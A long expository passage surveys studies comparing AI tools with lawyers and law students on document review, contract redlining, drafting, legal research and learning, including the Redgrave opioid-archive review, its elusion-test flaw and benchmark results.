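The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall isn't statistically significant, and it comes entirely from two of the five requests. Even a modest error rate can produce precision as low as the law students' 5 percent. Only about 2,500 documents in the collection were responsive to that request, so if a reviewer wrongly accepted one in every 23 irrelevant documents, 95 percent of the documents they accepted would be irrelevant.

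Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had rejected on the last two requests. They attributed 65 percent to plain mistakes, such as rejecting an email whose sender planned to be "shredding 'till 11am" when the request was about destroying documents. They attributed another 31 percent to misreading the guidelines and thought only 4 percent were debatable.

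The study is good evidence that people can do better by reading a small, well-chosen part of a collection than by reading everything. It does not show that software judges documents better than people do, though many lawyers took it as proof of that. People had read every document that the Waterloo team produced, so human judgment was part of the winning method. Grossman and Cormack also chose these two teams out of eleven because they seemed the most likely to beat manual review.

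### The 2020–21 dispute

In 2020 the litigator Robert Keeling and three co-authors published an article defending human review. They described a real case in which software selected documents, lawyers read them, and subject experts then did a blind recheck of a sample of 1,602. According to the article, the lawyers' review raised precision from 80.7 to 96.4 percent and lowered recall by only 2.7 points.

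The figures were wrong. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, reconstructed the missing counts and estimated that precision had risen to only 89.3 percent, while recall had fallen from 75 percent to 71.7 percent. They added that both methods used software, so the comparison couldn't show that human review was superior to software.

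*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that the lawyers made errors and gives the counts. The lawyers marked 1,384 of the 1,602 sampled documents responsive, and the experts agreed on 1,190. The lawyers rejected the other 218, but the experts thought 57 of those were responsive. Human review therefore raised precision from 77.8 percent (1,247 of 1,602) to 86.0 percent (1,190 of 1,384) but lowered recall from 75 to 71.6 percent. Keeling and colleagues still considered the trade-off worthwhile because, in a production of millions of documents, the lawyers had withheld hundreds of thousands of irrelevant ones, some of them potentially sensitive.

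By then the two sides agreed that people who screen the software's choices remove irrelevant documents but also discard some responsive ones. In Keeling's case they discarded about one in 22 of the responsive documents they read, and a quarter of the documents they rejected were responsive.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, Keeling, now a managing partner of the law firm Redgrave, and three colleagues published a working paper with a result much less favorable to human reviewers. *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* describes two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry.

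The task was deliberately hard. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances. A mention of opioids or sales was not enough.

In one review, of a kind that large firms have bought for years, 24 contract lawyers worked for seven business days with an active-learning tool from the software company Relativity. Active learning is a form of TAR in which the software scores the documents, shows reviewers the highest-scoring ones, and uses their decisions to rescore the rest. This repeats until few responsive documents turn up, and the remaining documents go unread. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that the company's reviewers worked under Redgrave's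 supervision and didn't know they were part of a study.

For the other review, Redgrave used Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR for Review. The firm wrote prompts describing what counted as responsive, and the tool labelled each document and gave reasons for the label.

A subject expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's answers, and marked 73 as responsive. The scores below treat the expert's decisions as correct. The document counts are calculated from the published percentages.

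| | Generative AI | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Documents marked responsive in the sample | 224 | 120 |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Generative AI found more of the responsive documents than the team did, but it also wrongly accepted about one in six irrelevant documents, compared with one in 13 for the team. If the sample is typical, the AI marked about 10,000 documents in the full collection as responsive, and more than 7,000 of them were irrelevant.

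The 18 hours don't include time for people to read the 10,000 documents the AI chose, though a firm worried about handing over private material would probably want that done first. The managed review got through 30 to 40 documents an hour, depending on how many documents the 1,123 hours covered. At that pace, screening the AI's choices would take another 250 to 330 hours. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a saving of 98 percent, but with this screening it would be about 70 to 75 percent, which is still a large cut in routine work.

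Limited evidence on prices points to the same conclusion. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both services put generative AI review in a lower per-document price band than on-site review by lawyers.

### Comparing the same task

In October, Cormack and Grossman (2026) used Redgrave's own data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* to argue that the difference between 88 and 64 percent mostly reflects a difference between two tasks, rather than an advantage of generative AI over older software.

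In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software showed it to a reviewer who then marked it responsive. Nobody screened the generative AI's choices in this way. Cormack and Grossman therefore scored both tools twice, once with the contract lawyers' decisions as a filter and once without.

| Who has the final say | Recall, generative AI | Recall, active learning |
|---|---|---|
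| The contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software | 87.7% | 97.2% |

The older software had shown the reviewers about 71 of the 73 documents that the expert considered responsive (97.2 percent). They accepted 47 of these, so they must have rejected about 24, while the software missed only about two. The reviewers would also have rejected about 20 of the 64 responsive documents that generative AI found.

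But the 97.2 percent figure makes the older software look better than it was. To find those 71 documents, it had to show reviewers 34,409 of the 45,004 in the collection, or 76 percent. Showing them the same number of documents in random order would have turned up about 56 of the 73. Generative AI found 64 while marking only 22 percent of the sample. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the older software without human screening would probably make review unreasonably expensive.

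Their better evidence comes from another program, which they trained on just 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. It used a decade-old method but roughly matched generative AI on both recall and precision, at least on one collection. Once the documents were in the right format, it took eight seconds to train and run. Its decisions also overlapped slightly more with the expert's than the contract lawyers' did (36 percent against 32), even though it was trained on theirs.

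Both sides have something to gain. Cormack and Grossman invented the continuous active learning method that their reanalysis favours. Relativity sells the generative AI tool and distributes the Redgrave study. But Redgrave shared its data with its critics, so others can check the disputed findings. The firm's prompts remain confidential, and the study covered only one case, with one team and one attempt at writing prompts.

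Which software performs better matters little for the training of lawyers, because either way first-level review shrinks from tens of thousands of documents to a couple of thousand, or to none. In this study, contract lawyers lose that work rather than associates.

Cormack and Grossman caution against concluding that the contract lawyers were wrong about those 24 documents, because two sensible people can read a difficult request differently, and an overlap of 32 percent between the expert and the team is typical of earlier studies. The AI may have scored well partly because whoever wrote its prompts happened to understand the request as the expert did. Under its stricter setting, which counted only documents it had labelled responsive or highly responsive, its choices overlapped with the expert's by 42 percent. A prompt also applies one person's understanding to every document, whereas a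 supervisor has to get 24 reviewers to share the same understanding.

### A check that reported 100 percent

The managed review had its own quality check, and it reported a recall of 100 percent.

The team used an elusion test. When the active learning finished, they sampled the documents that the software had left unread and looked for responsive ones. They found none. Firms commonly turn the result of this test into an estimate of recall:

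estimated recall = documents marked responsive ÷ (documents marked responsive + responsive documents estimated to be in the unread pile)

With nothing in the unread pile, the numerator and denominator were equal, so the result was 100 percent. The calculation was correct, but it left out every document that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes the working paper's explanation that "the discard pile is not the only place a responsive document can be lost." The software also learned from each wrong rejection, which could make it score similar documents lower.

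Even a perfect elusion test would have missed the problem. At the scale of the expert's sample, reviewers marked 120 documents responsive, and the unread pile held about two responsive documents. The formula gives 120 ÷ 122, or 98 percent. It omits the 24 rejected documents and counts the 73 documents that reviewers wrongly accepted as successes.

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which ten experienced barristers reviewed 169,000 documents in a real Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. For one of the two tools, the researchers compared recall estimates from the elusion test and a blind check on six requests. In the blind check, an independent reviewer sampled accepted, rejected and unread documents. The elusion test's estimate was 16 to 36 points higher on five requests and 14 points lower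 on the sixth. Where the gap was largest, the elusion test gave 91 percent and the blind check 55 percent.

O'Halloran and colleagues give several reasons. Responsive documents are often so rare in the unread pile that a sample catches few or none. Where they are common, finding even a large number barely lowers the estimate. Reviewers usually check their own work, and they know they aren't supposed to find anything. The formula also assumes all earlier decisions were right.

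Their results suggest that which documents were checked mattered more than who checked them. Across the six requests, average recall was 70 percent in the barristers' own elusion tests and about 69 percent when an independent reviewer judged the same samples. The broader check put it at about 52 percent. An independent reviewer sometimes changed the estimate a lot, cutting it from 91 to 40 percent on one request, but on three others the independent estimate was higher than the barristers'. Grossman and Cormack were among the researchers, and the tool that did badly was a rival to theirs, which is a reason for caution about the comparison of tools. There is less reason for caution about the flaw in the elusion test, because it follows from the arithmetic.

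Keeling's 2021 defence of human review seems to have the same weakness. He and his co-authors estimated that the client's final production had a recall of 92.7 percent. They subtracted the estimated number of responsive documents left out of the review from the estimated total. This method appears to count responsive documents that lawyers had read and rejected as found, and their own sample contained 57 of them.

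Some American judges now require a broader sample. In *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), WilmerHale expects courts to treat generative AI review as another form of technology-assisted review (TAR).

A partner supervising the Redgrave team would have seen experienced reviewers, standard software and a perfect score on an accepted test. Knowing opioid law wouldn't have revealed the problem unless the partner had reread some of the rejected documents. The partner would have known to do that only by understanding how sampling worked in the test, which years of reading documents probably wouldn't teach. Supervision therefore requires some expertise that was never part of the apprenticeship that automation now threatens.

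### Ten changed answers

After the blind review, Redgrave's researchers showed the expert 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and the AI had marked responsive, this time with the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, another six to borderline.

Keeling considers this one of the study's most interesting results. The AI drew an expert's attention to documents he had misjudged, and he kept his own opinion in most cases, so he wasn't simply deferring to it.

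Cameron, an analyst of legal technology, objects that nobody tested whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. No second expert judged the ten documents. The researchers also didn't show the expert the AI's arguments against documents he had marked responsive, so the exercise could only add to the AI's successes.

People also change their judgments when they reread a document on their own. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who judged the same documents twice and whose two sets of answers overlapped by only 60 to 81 percent. The expert might have made some of the ten changes just by rereading the documents. The study had no group of documents that he reread without the AI's reasons, so it can't separate the effect of rereading from the effect of those reasons.

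Cameron goes too far in the other direction when he writes that the study observed automation bias. An expert who changes or softens 16 answers and leaves 135 alone could be showing that bias, but could also be a careful reader who had missed a few things.

The study's main finding holds either way. If all ten changes were corrections, the sample contained 83 responsive documents and the AI found 74 of them, or 89 percent. The managed review found between 57 and 69 percent, depending on how many of the ten its reviewers had accepted.

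The uncertainty matters more for supervision. Redgrave's results suggest that having an expert read the AI's reasons before deciding is an attractive way to use the tool. If the reasons help experts notice things, this makes the most of scarce expertise. If they are merely convincing, the firm loses the independent judgment it was paying for, and its records will show the expert and the AI agreeing more often. To find out, researchers could show experts good arguments for both right and wrong answers, in both directions, and have another expert judge the documents blind.

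### Worked example: a weak checker

The elusion test failed because it sampled the wrong set of documents. Even a check of every document can fail if the checker doesn't recognise the relevant ones that the review missed.

In this invented example, a collection contains 100 responsive documents. A review finds 64 and misses 36. A checker then rereads the whole collection and correctly accepts the 64, but may overlook some of the other 36. The checker therefore counts 64 responsive documents plus however many of the 36 he or she recognises.

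| Missed documents that the checker also misses | Calculation | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 36 | 64 ÷ (64 + 36) | 64% |
| Half of them | 64 ÷ (64 + 18) | 78% |
| All of them | 64 ÷ (64 + 0) | 100% |

The review is equally bad in all three cases, but reported recall rises as the checkers get worse. A firm that judged its software by these reports would therefore think the software was improving.

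A bigger sample doesn't correct for the checker's mistakes. If the checker misses half of the 36, checking more documents only makes the 78 percent estimate more precise. The usual margin of error covers chance variation in which documents are sampled, and assumes that the checker's decisions are right.

The accuracy of the estimate depends largely on which documents the checker overlooks. Suppose a checker misses half of all responsive documents at random, whether or not the review found them. That checker recognises 32 of the 64 documents the review found and 18 of the 36 it missed, and so reports that the review found 32 of 50, or 64 percent. This estimate is right even though the checker missed half the documents. The estimate is too high when the checker tends to miss the same documents as the review.

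Shared mistakes are quite likely in practice. A document that one lawyer finds obscure will often puzzle another, and two people who learned a request from the same memo may misread it in the same way. A lawyer who learned what counts as responsive by watching an AI system's answers could make the same mistakes as the system, and would then check its work poorly even if they did well on ordinary documents. The Redgrave study didn't test anyone trained this way, but a firm that replaces document review with another form of training has good reason to test whether its new checkers can recognise what the AI misses.

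### How much work one expert can supervise

Sampling lets a good checker assess a large review by reading a small part of it. Redgrave's expert read 1,000 documents, which was enough to show that a review of 45,004 documents by 24 people had failed. At 40 documents an hour, the pace of a fast contract reviewer, that reading would take about 25 hours. A second expert, to show how much the result depended on the first one's opinion, would have needed another 25 hours. Together, the two readings would have taken less than 5 percent of the time the managed review took.

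The size of the collection makes little difference to how precisely a sample measures recall. The 45,004 documents came from a collection of 1.4 million, and if responsive documents are equally common there, a random 1,000 from the whole collection would measure recall about as precisely. The width of the confidence intervals depends on how many responsive documents end up in the sample. Redgrave's expert had 73, so the intervals are some 16 to 23 points wide. In the Enron requests that Cormack's team worked on, typically about 0.6 percent of documents were responsive, compared with 7.3 percent in the Redgrave sample. At 0.6 percent, an expert would have to read about 12,000 documents to find 73, which would take 300 hours. Sampling more heavily from the documents that a review accepted can reduce this work, but experts can supervise far less when what they are looking for is rare.

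So a field might need far fewer experts to supervise document review than it once employed to do it. The expert's judgment also matters more. Some of the mistakes made by 24 reviewers may cancel out, but a misconception held by the one person who sets the standard affects the score of everything measured against it.

None of these studies tested whether reading documents for years produces that kind of expert, and the little evidence they offer isn't encouraging. In the 2009 exercise, law students achieved recall of 76 and 80 percent on their two requests, while professional reviewers achieved 25, 37 and 79 percent on their three. The requests were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that doing the work professionally makes people better at it. Recall also doesn't measure the knowledge of the case that associates used to gain from reviewing.

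The good news about sampling also applies only to some legal work. Cameron points out that every result in the Redgrave study is a yes-or-no label. The researchers didn't test summaries, chronologies or case narratives, although lawyers already rely on AI for all of these. By sampling labels, an expert can estimate how many are wrong and how many responsive documents the review missed. But an expert could check every entry in a chronology, find the wrong ones, and still not notice that the most important meeting is missing.

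## Comparisons of AI and lawyers in contract work and legal research

Outsourcing took document review away from many associates but left them contracts, drafting and research, so tests of AI on those tasks matter more for their training than tests on document review. By 2025, AI tools matched or beat practising lawyers on most of the well-defined tasks researchers tested, and newer models have since replaced those tools. AI did worse at deciding what to ask for in a negotiation.

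### How contract review works

Companies that sign many similar contracts usually keep a playbook, which sets out the terms they prefer, will accept and refuse. A reviewer extracts the relevant terms from a proposed contract, compares them with the playbook, and suggests changes. Lawyers call the last step redlining, because the changes are visible edits that the other side can accept or reject.

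*Contract Review Comparison*, published by Ivo, which sells contract review software, includes a typical example. The client prefers California law but will accept Delaware or New York, and wants disputes arbitrated after 15 to 30 days of negotiation. The proposed contract specifies Delaware law and lawsuits in Salt Lake City. A careful reviewer keeps Delaware law, which the client accepts, and replaces the lawsuits with negotiation followed by arbitration. One of the three redlines in Ivo's test did this. The other two switched to California law, and one of those still sent disputes to court.

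Extraction usually has a right answer, and so does comparison if the playbook is specific. Redlining also takes judgment about which changes are worth asking for.

### Finding the terms

In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a comparison of four legal AI tools with lawyers. Eight law firms supplied questions typical of their work and the points a correct answer had to include. A legal services company recruited "average" lawyers, who had two weeks to answer and didn't know they were in a study. A language model marked the tools' and the lawyers' answers against the firms' points.

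| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summaries | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Questions about court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting terms | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Research in company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The right-hand column flatters AI a little, because vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication.

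The gap between AI tools and lawyers in extracting information from contracts is small enough to be due to chance. Every tool could copy out a clause under the heading "Assignment". But when a contract disclaimed warranties in three separate places, every tool found at least one disclaimer and none found all three. A supervisor who read only the output would see a correct clause and no sign that others were missing. The lawyers weren't reliably thorough either. When the task was to pull 40 figures from three credit agreements, they got 39.2 percent right, and the best tool got 61.7 percent.

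The lawyers lost many marks by being brief. For example, they correctly answered that a client could end a contract for breach, but left out that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach first, which all the tools mentioned. That omission could hurt a client, so the lower mark seems fair, though lawyers who knew who was asking and why might have written more.

More recent work on extracting contract terms compares AI systems with each other. Researchers at the legal software company Onit had earlier found that models were at least as accurate as junior lawyers at contract review. Their *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) tests whether a small, specialised model can extract terms as well as large models can, and for less money.

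### Proposing changes

In the February tests, lawyers beat the tools most clearly at redlining. The report lists the score for Harvey, the better of the two tools, as 65.0 percent in a table and 59.4 percent in the text, but only the lower figure corresponds to a whole number of the 69 points counted. The tools often pasted in the client's standard clause when the task called for adapting the contract's own wording. Some of the gap between the lawyers and the tools came from a software problem, as the tools struggled to tell new text from old in a marked-up document. Vals tested the vendors' general assistants, not their dedicated redlining features.

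Newer results are mixed. In Ivo's test, three attorneys scored redlines of 19 contracts from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. Ivo's tool averaged 4.52, a general-purpose rival 3.50, and a lawyer with eight years' experience 4.56. The lawyer took about 32 minutes per contract and Ivo's tool under three. But Ivo was testing its own product against a single lawyer, and all three averages were below 5.

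RedlineBench, which micro1 built with the company Crosby, covers whole negotiations. Attorneys negotiated software contracts over four turns and wrote down what mattered at each one, and a panel of AI judges scored the models against those criteria. The best of four 2026 models scored 50.5 percent overall but only 30.3 percent on the opening turn, when it had to decide which terms in a clean contract to contest. Attorneys agreed most about those opening moves, so taste alone doesn't explain the models' low scores there. The models also accepted edits too readily, meeting 80 to 99 percent of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's edit but only 6 to 50 percent of those that called for rejecting it.

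No lawyer took the RedlineBench test, so it can't show how a junior lawyer would have done. It does suggest that AI redlines take longer to check than attorneys' redlines. Attorneys' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518, and a supervisor has to read the whole of a replaced passage to see what changed.

### Drafting and research

In September 2025 Anna Guo and colleagues at LegalBenchmarks.ai published a test of 13 AI tools on 30 contract-drafting tasks. The human baseline was in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. According to LawSites, the lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7 percent of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57 percent. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3 percent and the best lawyer 70 percent, a difference of one draft if both did all 30 tasks. According to HumanSignal, which supplied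 the scoring platform, language models scored the clear cases and people scored the doubtful ones.

The lawyers and the AI tools made different mistakes. One lawyer typed a 9 percent penalty where the instructions called for 10 percent, an error no tool made. But only a lawyer got a company's full details from a screenshot. On the tasks with high legal risk, 83 percent of drafts from specialised legal tools and 55 percent of those from general tools included a warning about the risk, while none of the lawyers' drafts did. The tasks were of junior to medium difficulty, so a tool that performs about as well on them as lawyers with ten years of experience can probably do much of the drafting that firms give to first-year associates.

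Vals AI's *VLAIR* report of October 2025 compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers from a US firm on 200 questions about American law. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing its source. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent. The AI tools scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. LawSites reports that the tools averaged 80 percent on accuracy alone, compared with 71 percent for the lawyers. It also notes that the three largest legal research companies did not take part in the study.

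Vals also reports that the tools beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers' wins averaged 9 points. Those margins would put the tools about 21 points ahead overall instead of 7, so Vals must have calculated the margins differently.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. One question asked what a California buyer can do if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and scored 100 percent. Some of the tools treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Nothing in the question mentioned securities, so the lawyers relied on knowing how people in finance talk. Juniors could plausibly pick that up from working on deals, though the study didn't cover where these lawyers had learned it.

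*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports on whole assignments rather than single questions. Each of the 50 tasks, such as reading an antitrust complaint and writing the client a memo on possible defences, would take a lawyer about six hours, roughly a day's work for an associate. CoCounsel, a product of Alexander's employer, Thomson Reuters, finished each task in under eight minutes. Experienced attorneys preferred its answer to the expert-written one on nearly 40 percent of the tasks and judged the expert's answer at least as good on the rest.

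Alexander considers it potentially more dangerous for an AI to cite a real case that doesn't support its claim (misattribution) than to invent a case, because everything about the citation looks credible.

### When there is an answer key

Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *Better Bill GPT*, tested how well AI checks law firms' bills against a client's billing rules. The researchers all worked for Onit, which sells legal software and so had an interest in the result. The correct answers came from the consensus of nine experienced reviewers, who examined 50 invoices containing 492 charges. The best models scored 92 percent on whether to approve or dispute an invoice, compared with 72 percent for experienced lawyers and 70 percent for lawyers in their first five years. On individual charges, the best model scored 81 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared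 with 43 percent for the experienced lawyers and 40 percent for the newer ones.

The study found no sign that years of practice help much with this task, though it had only about four lawyers in each group. Even for this task, the answer key was incomplete. The nine experts largely agreed on which charges to dispute but often disagreed about why.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in each of three real contracts and asked readers to work out from the rest of the contract what the parties had agreed. The hidden terms provided correct answers for a task that seems to depend on judgment. In one case, a musician cancels a show after a fall, and readers choose from four options to decide whether the booking agency still gets its commission, which it does. Across the three contracts, members of the public were right 55 percent of the time, lawyers and judges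 with a median of 18.5 years in practice were right 59 percent of the time, and six AI models were right 88 percent of the time.

Experience could mislead the lawyers. Many assumed that the buyer in a contract for bottles owed money only for signed purchase orders, as is common, but this one also made the buyer liable for its forecasts. The lawyers did worse than the public on that contract. The models had a similar weakness. They averaged 87 percent on 119 newer contracts, but only about 60 percent when the hidden term went against the usual market or legal rule.

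The models also tended to make errors on the same contracts. All six missed the same five. If each model had been wrong independently about 13 percent of the time, all six would almost never have missed even one contract in common. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, which implies that when one model is wrong about a contract, another is also wrong roughly 60 percent of the time. This supports Catalini and colleagues' concern about shared blind spots, especially for contracts with unusual terms.

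### The professors who preferred AI

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with law professors at answering students' questions. Sixteen American professors who used the same contracts casebook wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40 of them. The professors answered one another's questions briefly and mostly without looking anything up, as they might in office hours. Two Google tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM also had the casebook.

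The professors then judged 2,918 pairs, each with one human and one AI answer, without knowing which was which. They chose the answer they would rather give a student and flagged as harmful any that might mislead a student or hinder learning. They preferred the AI answer 75.33 percent of the time, and flagged 3.53 percent of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06 percent of professors' answers.

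Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* adds that every professor preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56 percent of the time. AI's lead was almost as large on hypothetical cases as on recalling rules. Having the casebook gave NotebookLM no advantage. Individual professors' own answers won between 3 and 51 percent of their comparisons with AI. The share of answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1 percent for one professor to almost 40 percent for another, so at least one professor had a lower rate than either AI tool.

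In a follow-up, an AI judge ranked newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.4, above Gemini. AI judges have known biases, such as favoring long answers, so the exact order is less reliable than the professors' assessment.

### Does preference measure correctness?

The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, and found that stylistic features such as clarity and a confident tone explained only part of the professors' preference for the AI answers. The professors also agreed with each other more than personal taste would predict. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga argues that two opposing legal arguments can both be good, so the test is whether AI meets the standard lawyers use to judge each other's arguments.

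Asking professors which answer they prefer is a reasonable test for a policy question, where there may be nothing better than expert agreement. It is weaker for a question about what a rule says, because an answer that states the wrong rule fluently can win the comparison and avoid being flagged as harmful if the judge doesn't notice the error. The study had no independent answer key to catch such errors. Arbel and Hoffman did have one, and the models they tested beat lawyers by a wide margin, so the professors' preference probably reflects more than style.

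Boston worries that a model that reproduces a profession's typical work will satisfy evaluators from that profession but miss less conventional arguments. The models' trouble with unusual contract terms gives this concern some support.

Experts who write worse answers than AI can still improve its work by checking it. If the study's harm flags were accurate, about 35 of every 1,000 AI answers are harmful. Suppose professors check 1,000 answers and catch 28 of the harmful ones, but also wrongly reject 5 percent of the good ones, or 48. They rewrite all 76 rejected answers, and because 12 percent of their own answers are harmful, about nine of the rewrites are too. With the seven they missed, students get 16 harmful answers instead of 35. If the professors answered all 1,000 questions themselves, students would get about 120. But if the professors wrongly reject more than about one good answer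 in five, students get more harmful answers than they would without the checking.

The catch rate and the 5 percent are invented, and professors might write better answers by revising the AI's than by working unaided. Still, a checker's value depends heavily on knowing when to leave an answer alone, which the study didn't measure.

### Doing the work and checking it

None of these tests gave lawyers AI work containing known errors and counted how many they found. The closest result comes from the drafting benchmark reported in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025), where lawyers who used AI produced reliable drafts 61.5 percent of the time, about five percentage points more than lawyers alone. The gain could have come from lawyers correcting the AI's mistakes or from the AI correcting theirs. The 61.5 percent rate is also well below that of the best tool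 alone, though the lawyers may have been using weaker tools.

Lawyers seem to know that checking is the bottleneck. When the benchmark's researchers asked 72 of them what would make them use AI more, 35 percent chose easier verification and 21 percent chose better accuracy. Checking was also a problem for Vals, which used a language model to mark the answers in its February tests because it estimated that marking them all by hand would take one person more than 400 hours. Experts still had to write the standard that the model applied. A profession with fewer experts would find it harder to run tests like these, and so to know how far it could trust its tools.

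The comparisons also don't measure what juniors would learn if AI did this work or explained it to them. A clear answer from an AI tutor could help a confused student, or it could spare the student the effort of working the problem out. The professors judged only the answers, and Nyarko says how best to use such tools for learning is "still an open question". Answering it requires trials that test what students can do after working with AI.

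## Experiments on whether AI use harms law students' reasoning

Law students are convenient subjects for testing how AI affects learning because they can do realistic assignments, cost less than associates, and will soon start legal careers. Researchers have run several experiments with them since 2023, but most measured the quality and speed of the students' work while they had AI. A trial published in April 2026 took the AI away and tested what students could then do alone, and the results surprised the researchers.

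### How AI could stop juniors learning

Cline argues that AI interferes with learning in three ways: through drafting, through research, and through lawyers' sense of how sure to be.

A junior lawyer who writes a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to throw out a case at the start, has to recall the law, arrange it, notice what is missing and commit to a position. If she edits an AI draft instead, she can skip most of that. Cline thinks a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft, and that an associate who has written forty of these motions has an intuition she wouldn't get from reading forty excellent ones.

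Legal research teaches a junior lawyer the surrounding law as well as the answer. Someone who wants to know whether a court has power over an out-of-state company reads the leading cases, follows later ones, and finds out where courts disagree. Cline calls the resulting mental map "doctrinal geography". If an AI tool answers the question with the three most relevant cases and a summary, the junior never sees the surrounding law.

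Lawyers learn how confident to be largely by getting things wrong, for instance by losing a motion they expected to win. AI answers are neatly formatted, with many citations and little hedging, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Cline worries that junior lawyers who start their careers using such answers will judge the strength of a case by how confident the AI sounds.

Her support for the research argument is weaker than it looks. She cites a 2006 paper by Kirschner, Sweller and Clark for the value of unguided exploration, but *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* argues nearly the opposite. They hold that beginners learn more from explanations and worked examples than from finding their own way, and that guidance matters less once people know the subject. If that applies to law, a good AI summary might help a novice as a worked example does. Learning theory therefore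 gives reasons to expect benefit as well as harm.

### What students produce with AI

In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law exams with and without GPT-4, the best model available at the time. GPT-4 improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions. Duncan reports in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* that the 48 students scored 29 percent higher on average with GPT-4, but that weaker students scored 45 percent higher and top students 20 percent lower. Researchers call this narrowing of the gap between strong and weak students a levelling effect.

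*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial. About 60 students drafted a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, using GPT-4 for two of the four. The Hindu reports that GPT-4 cut the time they spent on the complaint by 32 percent but measurably improved only the contracts. Where AI improved quality, the weakest students gained most.

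Newer AI tools improved the quality of students' work more than earlier ones did. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each of 127 students did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools improved the students' work and raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent. Using o1-preview also deepened their analysis, and using Vincent didn't increase the amount of invented material in their work.

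How a tool presents its help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, AI summaries, or no help. Highlighting cut the time needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and improved nothing, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). One possible reason is that highlights direct students to the right part of the complaint, while a summary is another document to read and check against the complaint.

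None of these experiments tested whether students learned anything. A student could draft a better contract with AI without learning more about contracts.

### Taking the AI away

In the autumn of 2025, four law professors at the University of Minnesota tested whether using AI harms law students' reasoning (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*). They randomly assigned about 100 second- and third-year students to two groups. Both groups worked on an unfamiliar topic, servitudes on personal property. These are restrictions that stay attached to a thing other than land when it changes hands, such as a condition on resale.

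Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo explaining the legal rule, using five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, with the first memo at hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
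| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Before the trial, the researchers registered their prediction that the AI group would write better first memos but do worse on the second, because they wouldn't have absorbed the material. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that research outside law had suggested that people who use AI think less carefully about what they read, so he expected these students to be lost without it.

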